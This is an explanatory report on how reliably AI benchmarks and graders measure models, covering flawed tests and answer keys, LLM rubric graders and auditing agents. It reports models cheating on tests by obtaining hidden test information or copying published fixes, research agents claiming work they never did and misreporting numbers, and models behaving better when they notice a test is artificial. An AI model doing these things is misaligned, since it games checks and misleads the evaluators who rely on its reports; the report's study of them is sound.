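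These examples concern the grader's instructions, but a simple grader's verdicts can be harder to check. Malaquias and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, argue that a single overall score hides the reasoning behind it and requires a strong grader to weigh many qualities at once. Separate verdicts on each quality also guard against the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* grades one criterion at a time for this reason, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, offer the same remedy in their grading software.

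Separate verdicts also let an evaluator find which criteria a grader fails on. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested models on student answers in economics and medical education. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with a model did not lower the raters' agreement. An evaluator could let a model grade those 91 and keep people for the other 12, but could not have told them apart from a single overall score. The best configuration varied between tasks and criteria, so the study recommends checking each one against human ratings before use.

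SESSE's votes have a similar use. In 48% of the cases where its verdict differed from the one-call verdict with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two responses were so similar that most questions didn't apply. Such cases may point to weaknesses in the benchmark's labels as well as in the grader. An evaluator investigating a disputed result may find the record of votes worth losing a point of accuracy and making the extra calls.

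A grader that is easy to inspect can still be wrong, of course, and this applies even to a few lines of code.

### The kinds of structure that do worse

The evidence is clearest against steps in which a model invents the grading standard, such as rewriting the experts' rubric, splitting an overall judgement into its own criteria, or tuning weights and prompts on synthetic examples. In the RAND study, these steps rarely improved accuracy and sometimes made it much worse. Some of the worst results probably came from faults that a developer could have fixed, but a method that needs such close supervision is a poor default. Evidence from mathematics also counts against debate and self-questioning, but it comes from only one study.

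The argument for simpler graders is much weaker when the added structure comes from the task itself. Expert-written items helped smaller graders on BioTAQ, where people also score item by item, and structured reasoning often helped in mathematics. Averaging over graders and prompts chosen in advance is more complex than using one of each, but it reduces noise and opportunities for gaming.

An evaluator can test whether the proposed pipeline is more accurate for a particular task by grading the same real, human-scored outputs with the pipeline and with a single call that uses the original rubric. If the pipeline is no more accurate, it is worth using only if it has some other benefit, such as a record of separate verdicts.

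## Simple checks that give consistent but wrong scores

A **programmatic check** is fixed code that scores an output, such as a unit test or a comparison with an answer key. It can give the same wrong verdict on every run, like the spelling rule in MMAD's scoring code. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question in which the correct answer, 200 mL, appears twice. Comparison with the answer key marked all 20 responses from the model Qwen3-14B wrong, including one that correctly calculates 200 mL.

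Suppose an evaluator replaces the grader in the farm task with a script that searches the model's results file for "1.8". If the model writes 0.018, the script rejects correct work. If the model reports 1.8% but never explains the duplicate farms, the script accepts incomplete work. If the script reads only "results.csv" and the instructions never mention that name, it tests an unstated requirement. And if the model copies the expected answer from a leftover file, the script passes it even though it didn't do the task.

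A check is less sensitive if it rejects correct work or tests unstated requirements, which lowers scores. It is less specific if it accepts incomplete work or rewards unearned passes, which raises scores.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The software bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair. Its fix must pass two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The project's developers wrote the tests, usually to check one particular repair.

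OpenAI knew that faulty tasks could cause trouble, so when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept only 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the code that a correct repair didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The other seven had various problems.

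One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation". The developers chose that name for their own repair, and it appears nowhere in the task, so a working repair that uses a different name fails before the tests run. In another task, the developers had fixed three bugs in one mathematical function. The description covers one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

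GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, so this material was probably in their training data.

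A faulty test can fail a model that works from the description and pass one that has memorized the published fix. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, more than the gap between many leading models' scores. Some of the passes may have been good guesses, but others probably reflect memorization.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too.

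An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two reviews. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

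The two reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure whether they agreed that a task was broken. The engineers often chose several faults for one task. They called tests that check too little and let incomplete repairs pass the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The reviews weren't fully independent, since the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own view.

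Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

### Why the share of broken tasks is not the error in a score

The headline figures of the two audits, 59.4% and about 30%, have different denominators.

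| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that people reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 often failed them | An automatic filter flagged them |
| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |

As a share of the whole benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro has more known faults than SWE-bench Verified, although the headline figures make SWE-bench Verified look about twice as faulty. The comparison of shares is also uncertain, because the audit of SWE-bench Verified left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and some of those may have tests that are too easy to pass.

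Whichever share an evaluator uses, it counts tasks that *could* produce a wrong verdict. The error in a particular model's score is

share of tasks wrongly passed − share of tasks wrongly failed

Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are broken, 20 because their tests are too strict and 10 because their tests check too little. Model A writes correct repairs for 14 of the 20, but the tests reject 9 of them. It also writes incomplete repairs for 4 of the 10, and the tests pass all 4, so its score is 5 points too low. Model B does work of the same quality but has memorized some of the published repairs, so the tests reject only 2 of its 14 correct repairs and its score is 2 points too high. The broken tasks therefore create a false gap of 7 points between the two models.

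SWE-Bench Pro's results show that models often pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 56 were. OpenAI doesn't break these passes down. Some may be correct repairs that happened to satisfy a strict test, and others may be incomplete repairs that passed a weak test.

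According to The Decoder, some models also passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying the solution from a project's history, so the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents in June. After the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points and moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The 11-point rise shows how much one component can affect a combined ranking, but it doesn't measure the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, because DeepSWE contains different tasks.

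### Wrong answer keys

Comparing an answer with a key is about the simplest check, but it only works if the key is right. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint from 1 December in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

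One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

Correcting these keys would raise every model's score by about 1.1 points (61 ÷ 5,406) and leave the order of the models unchanged, because Yue and Vance chose questions to which all twelve models had given the same answer. A wrong key can change the gaps between models only on a question where the models disagree, and a search for unanimous disagreement with the key skips those questions. The search missed 51 of the 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review had corrected.

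That earlier review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), produced MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of the benchmark. Annotators checked whether each question was clear and had exactly one valid answer, and whether that answer matched the key. Many of the wrong keys they found in virology belonged to easy questions, which suggests that a program had misread the source textbook. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* describes a similar error in mathematics, where the program that built the key took the last boxed expression in a worked solution as the answer, although the solution gives 6.

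Strong agreement among models on an answer marked wrong is still useful evidence that the question or its answer key is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and six of those questions had either a wrong key or more than one correct option. But all 37 models failed 160 questions, and according to the paper, most keys are right. When models choose different wrong answers, the question may just be hard.

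Other automatic searches also miss many flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. The warning signs found between two and four of the nine, so the paper recommends them only for choosing which questions people should check first.

### What an audit of failures leaves out

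Faults are easiest to find among the questions that models fail. Two recent preprints measured how much the choice of questions matters. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing how any model had answered them. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Claude had rejected, and the rejection stood only if the defence failed.

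| Questions | Number | Flags that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models failed | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models answered correctly | 60 | 0 | 0% |

An auditor who looked only at the first row might think that most of the benchmark was broken. Of the 65 flags in that row, only 18 mark plainly wrong answer keys, and one marks an outdated key. The rest mark ambiguous questions or questions with a second defensible answer. The auditor that produced these flags is a language model, so it may share some of the tested models' mistakes, which would help explain the zero in the last row.

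Human experts have found faults in easy questions as well as hard ones. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, 17 groups of experts reviewed 40 shuffled questions. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the 20 hardest and revising 5 of the 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly.

OpenAI's audits show a similar pattern. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could easily miss tests that check too little, which are easier to pass. It doesn't list such tests as a category, although the SWE-Bench Pro audit, which screened every task, does.

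Auditing only the failures is risky because, if an evaluator corrects every unfair one, the remaining errors all raise scores. It is safer to have people judge a random sample of passes and another of failures, which gives the programmatic check an ordinary calibration set.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model passes a test by cheating, the evaluator records a pass even though the model didn't do the work as intended. METR, a non-profit research institute, had this problem on a large scale when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026.

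METR reports a model's **time horizon**, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To find it, METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model cheated on some tasks, in documentation quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

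METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much work the model completes within the rules. It is accurate as a measure of what the model is able to do only if the model would have failed every task it cheated on had it worked honestly. The model would probably have passed some of them, so 11.3 hours may be an underestimate.

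Leaving the runs out assumes the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable. This rule also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

Counting cheating as success assumes either that passing the test is what should be measured or that the model could honestly have solved every task it cheated on. The result is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

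The estimates differ so much partly because few tasks are long enough to test a model like this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model honestly solved two of five long tasks, cheated on two and failed one, its success rate would be 40% if cheating counted as failure, 67% if the evaluator left those runs out and 80% if cheating counted as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so whether it is shorter or longer than these tasks depends on how the evaluator scores the two cheating runs.

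METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Each interval covers the uncertainty under one rule but not the uncertainty about which rule is right. The standard rule's interval ends at 40 hours, below the 71 hours that another defensible rule gives. Cheating that METR misses also counts as success under all three rules. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might find a different rate.

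METR instead judged the model using benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

Converting test results to hours introduces a separate error, even when every pass is legitimate. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to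 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Automatic scoring also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Automatic scoring can explain only part of this gap, because the companies' measurements differ from METR's in many ways and the projections add further errors. But even if a test suite scores every answer correctly, its results may be weak evidence of how well a model does work that no test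 can score.

### Correcting a check and rescoring every model

The best argument for simple checks is that people can find and fix specific faults in them, such as a wrong answer key or an overly strict test. The evaluator can then rerun the corrected check on every model's stored outputs at almost no cost, and any change in the scores must come from the correction. Evaluators can also regrade stored outputs with a model grader, but adding a sentence to its prompt may change verdicts on tasks that had nothing wrong with them.

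This can take little work. Before scoring models on several statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared every question that at most one model had answered correctly with the original exam materials, and corrected two wrong keys, both in the same exam. On the medical benchmark, removing all 125 flagged questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two models that had been tied. The rise alone doesn't prove that the keys were wrong, since removing questions that every model failed always raises scores.

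Rescoring works less well when the problem is in the instructions. If a task describes one bug and the tests cover three, the evaluator can delete the extra tests and rescore. But if the instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour, the stored outputs can't be used and every model has to attempt the task again. Corrected tests also can't show how a model would have scored if it hadn't memorised a published solution or cheated.

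Finding the faults can also be expensive. OpenAI needed at least 828 expert reviews for the 138 tasks in its first audit and about 1,430 for the 286 in its second. After each audit, it advised against relying on the benchmark and did not publish a repaired version. OpenAI says AI agents now make such searches much cheaper. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents found most of the broken tasks that the engineers found, but they were weakest at spotting tests that check too little and so give models credit for unfinished work.

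## When complex behaviour justifies a complex pipeline

A programmatic check can have a correct answer key and still miss most of what an evaluator wants to claim, because a single check measures one part of a behaviour and the claim usually covers all of it. In the farm task, a script that looks for 1.8% doesn't check whether the model explained the duplicate farms. Some behaviours appear only over many steps, such as keeping to a refund policy while a customer argues for twenty messages. Others have several parts that can fail separately, as when a replication's code runs but gives the wrong result.

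*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, found that 61.2% of them test something with sub-components, and it recommends measuring each sub-component separately. Yet 40.7% of the benchmarks score answers only by exact matching.

This argument shows that a simple check is incomplete, but not that a more complex pipeline is accurate. A grader may cover every part of the behaviour and still misjudge several. The case for a complex pipeline therefore depends on how well its grader agrees with experts about the parts the simple check leaves out.

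### Replicating a research paper

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Each agent writes its own code and a script that runs all of it. The pipeline then copies the work to a new machine and runs the script there to distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

The rubric for each paper is a tree that divides the whole replication into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each final requirement in less than 15 minutes. Each final requirement is that the code looks correct, that the code ran, or that the result matches the paper. The grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, passes or fails each one separately, and each larger requirement receives the weighted average of the scores below it. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 final requirements, and each rubric took several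 weeks to write with one of the paper's authors.

A results-only rubric would measure replication directly but give no credit for partial progress. If the rubric covered only code, the grader would have to judge whether a program works without running it. Starace and colleagues released a cheaper, code-only version of the benchmark, which shows how much the other stages add. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one. The correlation between its two scores was only 0.48, so the code score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. Scores on the same paper also vary a lot between runs, which lowers the correlation, but checking the code is clearly a poor substitute for running it.

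To test the grader, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a grader's passes that are right with the share of correct items it passes. A perfect grader scores 1.

| Requirement | o3-mini | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Code looks correct | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Code ran | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Result matches | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.49 |

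The grader was weakest on code, which is also where the agents earned most of their credit. The best agent in the main experiment scored only 21%, and at scores this low, even a small rate of wrongly passed requirements could account for much of the result. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.83, a submission that met 20% of the requirements would score 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 30%. Expert grading would avoid some of this error, but Starace and colleagues estimate that it takes 12 hours and costs $1,200 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

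Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) extend the design to chemistry, photonics, robotics and other fields in a successor, *PAPERBENCHX*. They also rerun each submission from scratch and report separate scores for building the scientific model, running it and validating the paper's claim. The ten agents averaged 63% on modelling, 62% on execution and 43% on validation. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 scored above 90% overall. An evaluator who checked only that a sensible simulation had run would have passed many attempts that never established the paper's claim.

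The choice of summary also matters here, because GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of available credit on average but scored above 90% on only 14% of tasks. Fixed code checks units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the parts that need scientific judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the ten agents, so any self-preference would raise its own score.

### Research without a known answer

Unlike a replication, new research has no published result to compare with. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to list the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its logs. A grader that sees only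 the finished paper could easily miss such failures, which is a strong reason to give it the code and logs as well.

The scientists then read three of the AI-written follow-ups to each paper, without knowing which agent had written them. Lee, Kim and colleagues split the scientists' comments into individual judgements and compared these with the grader's verdicts. The percentages are averages over the papers.

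| What the scientists judged | Judgements | Covered by the rubric | Grader agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The perfect agreement in the first row is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy. No paper met every condition, so a grader that rejected everything might also have agreed with the scientists most of the time. The decline in agreement down the table is more informative. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this point, and the grader gave credit for both because the paper did contain the comparisons. More items of the same kind would not have helped, because the grader missed a weakness in the paper's argument.

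A long rubric can also make the final verdict unstable. Lee, Kim and colleagues had two graders each mark 52 papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating in all four runs on 93–95% of the rubric items, compared with 88–90% for GPT-6 Astra. But its overall grade was the same in all four runs for only 58% of the papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. A paper passes a condition only if it passes every item under that condition, so one changed rating can reverse the result. GPT-6 Astra's rating changes were probably more often on papers that had already failed for other reasons.

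### Medical advice

A medical answer can be accurate and still omit the advice to call an ambulance. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, therefore grades replies to realistic health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Each criterion describes something the reply should contain or avoid, and GPT-4.1 checks the reply against one criterion at a time.

OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on some of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, re-examined 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians (the average of its F1 for "met" and its F1 for "not met") was 0.709. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

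GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, which was not very well. Two physicians who judged the same case gave different verdicts about 22% of the time. Because 77% of verdicts were "met", two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore only about 0.38 between physicians.

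Stricter training of the physicians might not help much. Differences in their general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. The physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, with odds about 2.5 times as high as in clear cases. They were no more likely to disagree when the medical question had no settled answer. Evaluators could reduce some disagreement by adding the missing context, although missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the variance.

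The physicians' verdicts also test only part of the grader's work, because they cover just 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Most criteria are specific to one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench's rubrics and grader to score 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria were of this specific kind. The grader could be more accurate on these, since a specific criterion such as "mentions the maximum daily dose" may be easier to judge than a general one such as "expresses appropriate uncertainty", but the physicians' verdicts can't confirm it.

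### Medical calculations graded step by step

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate quantities such as kidney function from a patient's notes. Its original check accepts any final answer within 5% of the correct value. A model can therefore pass after using the wrong formula or making two mistakes that nearly cancel out.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, had a model grade the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed all four. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. The new grading caught errors that the final answer had hidden, but accuracy also fell because Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty or outdated cases and tightened the tolerance. If the correct value is 10.65, the old check accepts 11.1, while the new one requires the answer to match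 to two decimal places.

The grader's mistakes can also lower the score. If it wrongly fails 5% of correct steps and the errors are independent, a fully correct solution passes all four steps 81% of the time (0.95⁴). That alone would reduce a score of 62.7% to 51%. Wang and colleagues compared the grader with experts on 46 questions.

| Step | Agreement between experts | Agreement between grader and experts |
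|---|---|---|
| Formula | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Values from the notes | 84.8% | 78.3% |
| Arithmetic | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Final answer | 95.7% | 97.8% |

The grader did worse than a second expert mainly at checking values from the notes, and with only 46 questions that gap could be due to chance. But agreement on the whole solution is lower than agreement on each step. If disagreements on different steps are independent, the grader and an expert agree on all four verdicts for about 61% of questions, and so do two experts.

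Separate grades also show what to repair. In one test, 72% of a system's failures began with the wrong formula. When Wang and colleagues let the system look formulas up, that share fell to 21% and overall accuracy rose from 26% to 65%. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have known that the system was often wrong, but not that letting it look up formulas would fix most of the errors.

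### Code fit to merge

Even sound software tests measure only whether code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it was ready to merge as it stood. The passing attempts needed about 26 minutes of further work on average.

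That result comes from 18 tasks and one model, so it is only a rough guide. METR followed it with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), in which maintainers reviewed AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

The acceptance rate for AI repairs needs adjusting because the maintainers accepted only about two thirds of the human repairs that their projects had already merged. If they accept one third of the AI repairs that pass the tests, an evaluator can divide one third by two thirds to get an adjusted rate of one half. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, assuming that reviewers never accept bad code and that they reject good code from people and models equally often. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors,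 had no chance to respond to comments. The results therefore describe first drafts and don't show that half of the repairs could not have been fixed.

### How an agent did its work

Some claims are about how an agent worked, such as whether it followed a required procedure or chose a sound method. Graders have had mixed results in judging these claims. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether agents had followed written instructions and completed their tasks. It agreed with human verdicts on 96% of 941 decisions (kappa of about 0.90), but all the runs were by one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

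*BIABench* (2026), a test of microscope-image analysis, shows that a grader with a similar agreement rate can still miss half of the critical mistakes. Its grader agreed with an expert on 97% of the most critical rubric items, but kappa was only 0.52. The expert marked only 8 of these 221 items as failed, and the grader caught 4 of them.

The same grader's scores averaged only 0.02 higher than the expert's on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two sets of scores correlated at just 0.54 across the 20 runs. The pipeline may therefore be adequate for estimating an agent's average score but unreliable for judging whether a particular run was sound.

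A good process score also doesn't guarantee a correct result. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), runs with a correct final answer earned 72% of the rubric points on average, while runs with a wrong one earned 46%. The benchmark uses its rubric to diagnose failures and a programmatic check to decide pass or fail, which is sensible when part of the claim has a definite answer.

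### Conduct in long conversations

The benchmark τ²-bench tests customer-service agents in conversations with a simulated customer. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the benchmark's built-in scoring and a model grader gave the same verdict on only 56% of 2,160 conversations. When the grader scored each conversation twice, its two verdicts matched 98% of the time, so random error explains little of the disagreement.

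In about 43% of conversations, the grader gave a pass and the built-in scoring gave a fail. The opposite happened in only 17 conversations, so the grader's pass rate was about 42 percentage points higher. A third automatic evaluator agreed with the grader in slightly more than half of the disputed conversations and with the built-in scoring in the rest, which didn't settle which was right. Only expert verdicts could show whether the built-in scoring is too strict or the grader too lenient. A team that switches from one to the other should not compare its new scores with its old ones.

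Auditing agents let a model run the whole conversation. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an evaluator describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the results of the tested model's tool calls and can return to an earlier point to try another approach. A separate grader scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception or flattery. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from one behaviour instead of one situation. It writes many scenarios to elicit that behaviour, runs them and estimates how often and how strongly the behaviour appears.

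A fixed list of questions can't replace this design, because the next useful message depends on what the model has just done. Anthropic tested Bloom's grading on 40 transcripts that people had scored. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the grader, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86. This shows that the grader puts transcripts in roughly the right order, but not that its scores are at the right level. Anthropic also tried Bloom on ten models that it had deliberately given an odd behaviour, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. This second test is valuable because it covers the scenarios and the auditor as well as the grader.

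### How simulated users and auditors change the behaviour

An auditor or simulated user helps produce the conversation that the grader marks, so its mistakes become part of the evidence. Suppose a model handles 80% of customers correctly, but in 10% of conversations the simulated customer gives the wrong order number, which makes success impossible. The measured success rate falls to 0.9 × 80% = 72%. Even a perfect grader that reads the transcript may attribute these failures to the model, unless it also has the instructions given to the simulated customer.

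Simulated people can also make a task too easy. A model that plays a customer may state the problem clearly, stay polite and accept the first reasonable offer. The agent's score is then weak evidence of how it would handle confused or angry customers. Comparing a sample of simulated conversations with real ones would reveal this bias. Checking the grader against experts on the simulated transcripts would miss it, because both would be marking the same unrealistic conversations.

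When an audit looks for misconduct, the measured rate depends on the auditor's skill:

measured rate = share of conversations that reach the relevant situation × rate of misconduct in that situation

If a model deceives users in 20% of the situations where it is under pressure, and the auditor creates real pressure in half of its conversations, the measured deception rate is 10%. A better auditor that creates it in 90% of conversations would measure 18% for the same model. An evaluator who upgraded the auditor between two releases might conclude that the newer model was more deceptive.

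The tested model may also notice that the situation is artificial. If it does so in 40% of conversations and then behaves well, a true misbehaviour rate of 20% appears as 12%. More capable models may be better at noticing, so this error can make newer models look safer. In other cases, an artificial story provokes behaviour that would rarely occur in practice. Using Petri, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The models seem to have responded partly to the structure of the story and not only to the harm in it.

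Evaluators can measure some of this error. They can run the same tested model with several auditors and treat the auditor as another source of variance, as with graders. They can also have people identify the conversations that reached the intended situation without a simulator mistake, and report the rate of misconduct among those. Excluding the other conversations introduces another bias if the tested model's behaviour affects which ones are excluded.

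### Levels and rankings call for different pipelines

Complex pipelines often trade bias for variance. They cover more of the claim, but each run costs more, so evaluators can afford fewer tasks, and extra graders and simulators add noise. The total error of a score combines both:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a simple check has a bias of 15 points and a standard error of 1, while a complex pipeline has a bias of 4 and a standard error of 5. The last row of the table compares two models, assuming that each method has the same bias for both and that errors are independent. The bias then cancels in the difference between the two scores, and the standard error grows by a factor of √2.

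| | Simple check | Complex pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 15 | 4 |
| Standard error | 1 | 5 |
| Total error of one model's score | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Error of the gap between two models | 1.4 | 7.1 |

The complex pipeline estimates a single model's performance much better, which matters when a developer must decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, but the simple check is much better for ranking models. If one model is truly 5 points ahead and the errors follow a bell curve, the simple check ranks the pair correctly more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 76% for the complex pipeline.

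This argument depends mainly on the assumption that bias is equal for both models, which is often false. Suppose the simple check is a set of tests that overstates one model's score by 15 points because the model writes working but unreadable code, and overstates a tidier model's score by only 5. The check then gets the gap between the models wrong by about 10 points. If the complex pipeline's bias is equal for both models, it ranks them more accurately than the simple check whenever the check's two biases differ by more than about 7 points. An evaluator can estimate this difference by having experts grade a sample of outputs from each model.

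On *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 credited each of the 11 tested models with meeting fewer rubric criteria than a grader trained to match physicians did. If the reduction is similar for every model, their ranking stays the same, but the share of physicians' criteria each model is reported to meet still depends on the grader.

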